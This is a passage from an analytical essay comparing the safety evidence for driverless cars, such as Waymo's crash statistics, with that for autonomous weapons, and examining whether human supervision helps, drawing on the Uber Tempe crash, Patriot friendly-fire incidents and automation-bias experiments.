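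An enemy, unlike other drivers, tries to make the machine fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, describes an experiment by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, using a squad of marines. Over those six days it reliably detected people who were walking normally. On the seventh day the engineers asked the marines to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

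Those were missed detections, which harm the army that relies on the system. An enemy can also try to cause wrong attacks, for example by parking real launchers beside lorries loaded with pipes, so that the attacker's munition kills civilians and the attacker loses either the use of the weapon or his reputation. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to imitate such an enemy, which they can do by having a team of their own people try to fool the weapon. This finds many weaknesses but doesn't produce a failure rate, because the rate depends on what a real enemy will think of after seeing the weapon in action. Earlier trials without errors also become weaker evidence of safety once the enemy has seen it.

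The Pentagon's operational test office, which checks weapons under realistic conditions independently of the people buying them, issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The department's engineers followed in February 2025 with a guidebook for tests during development. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the test office from 94 people to 46, saying that much of its work was redundant. The individual services also run tests, but the cut leaves fewer people outside the services to question a result of 300 out of 300.

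The strength of test evidence depends heavily on how narrow the weapon's job is. A ship's gun that fires only at objects flying towards it over open sea at several hundred metres per second will encounter a limited range of objects, and testers can present most of them. An enemy can vary a missile's path but can't easily make an airliner behave like a missile. A munition that searches a valley for lorries could encounter anything that happens to be there. Limits on time and area, like those the ICRC proposes, would therefore make a weapon easier to test as well as control, much as a small operational design domain does for a car.

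## Do these machines harm fewer people than humans do?

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of their injury rate with that of human drivers. Deaths are far rarer than injuries, so the cars have not driven far enough to settle whether they kill fewer people. No army has published similar data for autonomous weapons.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo reports that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 183 such crashes, against an expected 1,024. A crash counts if it injured anyone inside or outside the Waymo, even slightly.

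| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that the company must send to NHTSA. For the human column, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars use, which leaves out freeways, and divide the number of vehicles in injury crashes by the miles people drove on those roads. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers divide the result by 0.68 to include these.

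Researchers then adjust the human crash rate for location, because robotaxis go where passengers want them and some parts of a city are much more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If robotaxis do 70 per cent of their driving downtown, human drivers on the same mix of streets would average 6.2. A robotaxi rate of 1 is then 84 per cent lower than the human rate, compared with 69 per cent lower without the adjustment.

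Waymo doesn't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the comparison makes them look slightly worse than they are.

Chance is unlikely to explain the main result. If the estimate for human drivers is exactly right, 183 crashes are consistent with a true reduction of between 79 and 85 per cent. The range for serious injuries and deaths is wider, about 85 to 99 per cent, because the figures imply only three crashes against an expected 58. An error in the estimate for human drivers could shift the results by more than these ranges allow.

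### Studies and insurance claims

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023, and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. In 2025 the team extended the work to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types across all American operators.

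Waymo's latest figures show the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. A car that never runs a red light avoids many intersection crashes, but it can do much less about a driver who fails to stop behind it.

Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. People make liability claims when they think the other party should pay, so these figures leave out most crashes in which a Waymo was simply hit. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property claims and no injury claims. A later study of more than 25 million miles found 88 per cent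 fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Waymo had two injury claims in that study, where human drivers would have had about 26, and these counts are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 72 to 99 per cent.

### An outside check

Waymo employees took part in all of these studies, which is a fair reason for caution. The best answer to that concern so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 without using Waymo's correction for under-reporting. They had to deal with the opposite problem, because a robotaxi company must report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police.

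The three researchers read the account of every crash that operators of Level 4 cars reported. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. Of 736 crashes, they judged 159 to be possibly worth reporting to the police, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel. By that count, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). For crashes that caused injury or death, the reduction was 81 per cent (68 to 89 per cent).

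The researchers' judgments were subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on two crashes. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, which nobody outside the company has audited. A modest error in the mileage would change little, because the 82 per cent advantage would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of its reported miles.

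### Which streets and which drivers

The choice of which human drivers to compare Waymo with makes a larger difference. Teoh and colleagues used drivers across each urban region, without adjusting for the streets Waymo's cars use most. Their benchmark can be compared with Waymo's if their regional injury rates are divided by 0.68, as Waymo does with its own.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Humans, Waymo's estimate | Humans, whole region | Waymo's advantage on each |
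|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 71% / 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 65% / 66% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 84% / 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 | 90% / 64% |

The benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as the regional one. Some gap is reasonable, since the region includes quiet suburbs and Waymo drives a lot in the dense city. A gap this large still deserves an outside check, because San Francisco contributes more than any other city to the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. Even measured against the regional rates, which cover slightly earlier years, Waymo's advantage is at least 64 per cent in every city.

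The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars with few safety features. Automatic emergency braking can't explain a reduction as large as Waymo's, although Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics suspect the comparison mostly shows the value of that feature. According to Waymo, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those are only a quarter of all crashes. The second Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with cars built from 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

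Drunk and distracted drivers are harder to remove from the average, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo still has 64 per cent fewer than they do on its own benchmark. On the regional rates it has about 40 per cent fewer, which is much smaller than the headline figure but still substantial.

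Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be a better comparison, since they do the same job. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human ride-hailing drivers. At that point Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state's regulator. Waymo says there is still no public data on ride-hailing drivers that covers the full range of outcomes.

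Waymo's cities get little snow, but the human drivers in the comparison had the same mild weather, so this doesn't bias the result for those cities. Differences in speed are a bigger problem. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. People are less likely to be hurt at low speeds, and the researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no mileage data by speed limit.

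### Empty cars, other people's mistakes and deaths

A robotaxi driving between passengers has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and only 6 of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied ones, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from about 75 per cent to about 66, counting possible injuries for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and its advantage is just as large in crashes that set off an airbag.

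The record doesn't support some critics' suspicion that robotaxis cause crashes by braking unexpectedly and then count as the innocent party when someone hits them from behind. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 per cent less often than into the back of cars driven by humans, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymos ran into the car ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was the main contributor to only 5 of the 64 crashes, and perhaps to another 5.

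Waymo's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so lenient judgments about blame can't explain its result. But it omits harm that occurs without contact. If a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, for example, a patient could die without the incident appearing in a crash table. Philip Koopman, quoted by Infobae, argues that safety dashboards can serve as public relations that play down rare cases and traffic jams.

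The evidence is still weakest on deaths. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on the roads they studied, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, while Waymo's cars appear to have been in two. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. This comparison is better than one using the national death rate because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes on both sides. It suggests fewer deaths with Waymo's cars but doesn't quite rule out luck.

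The two fatal crashes, in San Francisco and Tempe, are probably among the three in Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category. Among human drivers, roughly a tenth of the crashes in that category are fatal. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's remaining crashes are unusually lethal, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen by 95 per cent too.

### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

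Waymo's safety record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. No company runs a public robotaxi service at that level, but the result shows why driverless cars shouldn't be treated as one technology with one safety record.

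American driverless car companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers usable mileage data, so researchers can't calculate other companies' crash rates in the same way. Amazon's Zoox reported 53 crashes between 2021 and 2024, of which Teoh and colleagues thought 10 might have merited a call to the police. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody can tell whether 10 is high or low. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, but a company's cars could have the same mix as human drivers and still crash ten times as often.

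Tesla's robotaxis appear to crash more often than human drivers, though the mileage figures are rough. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in Austin by November 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* gave a count of 14 in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, about four times the rate Tesla gives for minor crashes by average Americans, which is one per 229,000 miles.

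The comparison with humans is unsound, though, because the company's count includes minor bumps, while the human count includes only crashes that people report. By the same crude method, Dagens puts Waymo at one crash per 98,000 miles, which would make it more than twice as likely to crash as the average driver, even though its injury rate is far lower. Waymo says that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

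Comparing Tesla with Waymo is somewhat fairer, but 14 crashes are few enough that Tesla's true rate could be as low as one per 104,000 miles, about the same as Waymo's. Two things suggest that Tesla's rate is worse than that. The monitors may have prevented some crashes, and NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules in June 2025, just as Tesla's service began, so Tesla didn't have to report some scrapes of the kind included in Waymo's older record. Tesla also blacks out the descriptions of its crashes, and it didn't report until December 2025 that a crash that July had sent someone to hospital. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published that November in a newsletter hostile to the company, argued that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were growing faster than its miles.

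The Chinese company Baidu runs Apollo Go, the service whose cars stopped all over Wuhan in April 2026. Baidu said in late 2025 that an airbag had opened about once every 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 times per million miles. This rate is between Waymo's rate for airbags in its own cars and its rate for airbags in any vehicle. Baidu has published no crash-by-crash record that outsiders could check, and comparing its rate with that of human drivers in China would require local data on police reports and mileage.

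IIHS wants NHTSA to require every operator to publish its mileage, and Waymo supports the idea. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), David Harkey, the institute's president, said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That qualification seems right, since the studies didn't cover all cities, roads and software.

### Drones in Libya

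All of Waymo's comparisons depend on how many crashes its cars and human drivers have had, and how many miles each has driven. A similar comparison for weapons would need the number of wrongful attacks and total attacks by machines and by soldiers. Nobody has published these figures for weapons, and it is often unclear whether software or a person chose the target.

The best-known case is from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there for the Security Council, reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys of Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020, during their war with the government in Tripoli. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire,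 forget and find".

Many news reports described this as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill a person. The panel didn't claim that, and it didn't give an example of a Kargu-2 attacking on its own or say how many people one had killed. A weapon can also attack without a data link if an operator locked it on to a target before the link dropped, although the panel's word "find" suggests something more. The head of the manufacturer, STM, said in June 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The report is therefore good evidence that the drone was used in Libya, but weak evidence that it chose whom to attack there.

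### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is better documented, but most of the evidence concerns drones that follow a target a person has picked. A pilot steers a small drone by video until she sees a vehicle, then locks the software on to it. The drone flies the last few hundred metres alone, even if jamming cuts the video. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the vehicle. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

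If those figures are right, civilians near the front could benefit. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, almost six drones crash or explode somewhere else for every one that hits a vehicle. At 75 per cent, one drone misses for every three that hit. But a higher hit rate doesn't protect a family if the pilot mistakes their van for an army vehicle.

Reports of drones that select targets or time attacks autonomously are fewer and harder to check. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets using AI. The agency had wreckage to examine, but it also had an interest in how people saw Russia. That September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer that lets a few drones coordinate when each drops its bombs. People still approved the attacks, so the software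 chose the timing but not the target.

| What the software does | Who selects the target | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends targets or helps to plan attacks | An officer | Claude, in American planning of attacks on Iran |
| Follows a target to the point of impact | The drone's pilot | Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance |
| Searches an area and picks a target | The software | Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

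Evidence about one row of the table can't replace evidence about another. An officer may still catch an error made by recommending software, and a tracking drone can be right only if its pilot chose the right target. The claim that autonomous weapons are more accurate than soldiers concerns the last row, which has the least evidence.

### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Investigators at the scene of a drone strike would find much the same wreckage whether a pilot controlled the drone or it selected its own target. The army that launched it might have records of which it was, but has little reason to publish them during a war.

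Even careful counts of the victims don't separate those harmed by autonomous weapons from those harmed by human-controlled ones. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine recorded at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. They didn't classify the drones by how much software controlled them. Nobody knows how many drones the two sides launched in that period, or how many of their attacks were lawful. Most of these drones carried cameras that let a pilot see the target. The monitors pointed out that this should have made it easier to tell civilians from soldiers.

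The human error rate is just as uncertain. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published an investigation of American-led air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq. They visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes and found that one in five had killed a civilian, whereas the coalition's own figures implied about one in 157.

If an army showed that its autonomous weapon killed a civilian in 5 per cent of its attacks, that would be about eight times the rate for human crews by the coalition's figures, but a quarter of the rate by Khan and Gopal's. Neither set of figures separates mistakes from civilian deaths that a commander lawfully accepted.

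A few comparisons exist for narrower tasks. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since. But a test of tank recognition doesn't measure wrongful harm, which also depends on who is near the tank and whether its crew is surrendering.

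### Precision and the number of attacks

The idea that precise machines spare civilians depends on two claims, that they aim accurately and that they choose the right targets. Evidence from Ukraine gives some support to the first, since a drone that reaches its target doesn't explode somewhere else. There is no comparable evidence for the second.

Precision may also change how often an army attacks. If a new weapon kills half as many civilians per attack, but is so cheap and easy to use that the army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Robotaxis can also add traffic, and with it crashes, but a taxi company gains nothing from crashes.

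Armed forces could make a proper comparison, at least in private. The analyst Larry Lewis did so in 2013 with classified American records from Afghanistan. He found that during one year of the war, drone strikes were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, although officials had often described drones as more precise. His result shows that a weapon's reputation for precision can be a bad guide to how many civilians it harms, but it can't show how autonomous weapons would perform, because people piloted both kinds of aircraft. No army has yet published the figures that would test Ronald Arkin's hypothesis that robots could perform better than soldiers.

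## Does a human supervisor make them safer?

Because there is so little data on how often most of these machines make deadly mistakes, regulators and armed forces often rely on a person who can step in when a machine goes wrong. A system may need a person to approve each action, have a person who watches and can intervene, or run without a supervisor.

| Arrangement | Car | Weapon | If the person does nothing |
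|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action ("in the loop") | Suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it | Fires only when an operator authorises it | The machine doesn't act |
| Watches and can stop it ("on the loop") | Level 2 car, or a test car with a safety driver | Fires unless an operator stops it | The machine carries on |
| Absent ("out of the loop") | Robotaxi with nobody at the wheel | Loitering munition with no radio link | The machine carries on, and nobody can stop it |

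A distracted supervisor delays a machine that needs approval to act, but lets mistakes go ahead if the machine acts unless stopped. Level 3 cars fall between having a human watch the machine and having no supervisor, since the driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the car asks.

### Why watching is hard

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment on why radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. After the first half-hour they missed noticeably more jumps. Someone supervising an automated weapon may have even less to do. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) quotes an American general who wanted to know how to keep missile crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

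A person who isn't in control also loses track of the situation. A driver who has just overtaken a cyclist knows the cyclist is there, but a supervisor who looks up from a phone has to work out where everyone is before he can act sensibly. He needs time to notice the problem, understand it and respond, and in an emergency he may not have enough.

Better software makes supervision harder, because people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 100 miles, and the driver is alert and fails to do so one time in 1,000. The car crashes once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that the driver needs to intervene only once every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and fails one time in 50. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often. The figures are invented, but they show why a company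 can't assume that better software will always make its supervised cars safer.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a safety driver in the front seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver | Speed |
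|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console | 44 mph |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down | 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and vehicle, and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down | 45 mph |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down | 45 mph |
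| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down | 44 mph |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact | 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road | 41 mph |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel | 39 mph |

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but it did not warn the driver when the wait began. If the crash still looked unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software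 recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, staged a similar crossing on a track, a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

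Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

The driver's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, on the road where the crash later happened. At 44 mph a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond.

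The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Dividing the blame this way seems fair, because watching television was a serious breach of her duties, but Uber relied on her to respond to emergencies after it had removed the second person from the car and disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Either of these might have compensated for her mistake.

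### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, the American air defence system that shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has two modes. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

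The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those used worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery could also have checked a simpler identification code, but nobody had loaded the codes, perhaps because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

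American investigators blamed the failed identification equipment and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, which shows that an operator can follow procedure and still kill the wrong people.

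Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. John Hawley, an army psychologist who led a study of the crews after the war, describes what happened on 2 April. A radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

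The official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In it, two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile. Each crew's report made the others more confident, and the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people at several control stations failed to catch the error. If the same interference had affected both batteries' radars, their agreement was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed.

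The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Hawley (2007) reported in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Crews who had learned to trust the system without question had no reason to expect such errors.

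The board recommended more operator control, and *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an army briefing that recommended operating the system manually. Hawley doubts that a change of mode is enough, because an undertrained crew will approve whatever the computer recommends. Too much control can also make the weapon useless. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

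People can also make this mistake without an automatic mode. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### How long drivers take to regain control

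A Level 3 car avoids some of the problems of constant watching by warning the driver when it needs help. Researchers usually test this in simulators, where they give people another task, sound a warning and time their response.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded more slowly if they were holding a phone or doing something that took their eyes off the road. Some drivers take much longer than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to resume control when there was no emergency. When they had been reading a newspaper, half took longer than about 6 seconds, and the slowest took 21. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in 6 seconds and 640 metres in 21. People would probably respond faster in a real emergency.

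In a 2013 study, Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich warned 32 people either 5 or 7 seconds before a hazard. Those with less time decided faster but generally made worse decisions. Drivers also don't regain full control as soon as they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

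A safe Level 3 car must therefore be able to cope if the driver responds late. Under the UN's 2021 regulation on automated lane-keeping, the car generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it starts to stop. This is much better than relying on the driver to respond in time, though stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

### Trusting a machine's advice

A supervisor who must approve each action has more control than one who only watches, but only if she is willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting the output of a reliable machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar error when they disregarded their instruments' readings on the Iranian airliner.

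Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the participant then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

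People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are small, and some of the switching was probably sensible, because participants were barely better than chance at the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

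Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23 per cent. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

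Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help people better judge when to trust advice. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had less reason to accept advice. The two surveys were also three years apart. The result is encouraging for training, but it doesn't show how an officer would behave ten hours into a shift.

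In a third experiment, people were much more willing to change their minds. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to classify one of the images from memory. A robot then gave its own classification, and the participant decided whether to kill. The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their judgment in most cases when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. A robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen, though people trusted the most humanlike virtual robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

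The participants were less sure of what they had seen than an officer with a video feed would be, which probably made them easier to sway. How easily people are swayed may also depend on the type of question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none described following its advice blindly. But this only shows what people say about a machine's moral advice. An officer who would never let a computer decide whether killing is justified might still believe its identification of a vehicle as a rocket launcher.

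### When supervision helps

Supervision works best when the person has time, a manageable number of alarms and information that the machine lacks. Remote assistance for robotaxis can offer all of these. When a car meets something it can't interpret, such as a closed road or a police officer directing traffic, it sends a question and camera images to a remote worker. The worker answers or suggests a path, but the car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo says its system works this way. Because the car can usually stop and wait, the worker doesn't need to react within a second.

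Remote driving is riskier because a person steers the car over a network. With a quarter-second delay, a car going 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres before it responds to her.

Remote assistance also lets one person help many cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works as long as the cars don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars handled thousands of dark traffic lights but also sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked traffic.

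A remote assistant can also be wrong. In January 2024 a Waymo drove through a red light in San Francisco after a remote worker gave it a mistaken instruction, and a moped rider fell. Remote assistance also helps only if the car detects that it needs help. Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg for more than four seconds, but it didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to answer a request for help.

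Where a person does have to watch, engineers can make the job easier. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that set off an alert in the car and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and limited the cars to 25 mph. After the war in Iraq, the US Army taught Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications, although Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs made people check a machine's output for themselves, and in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

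### Rules that count a person as a safeguard

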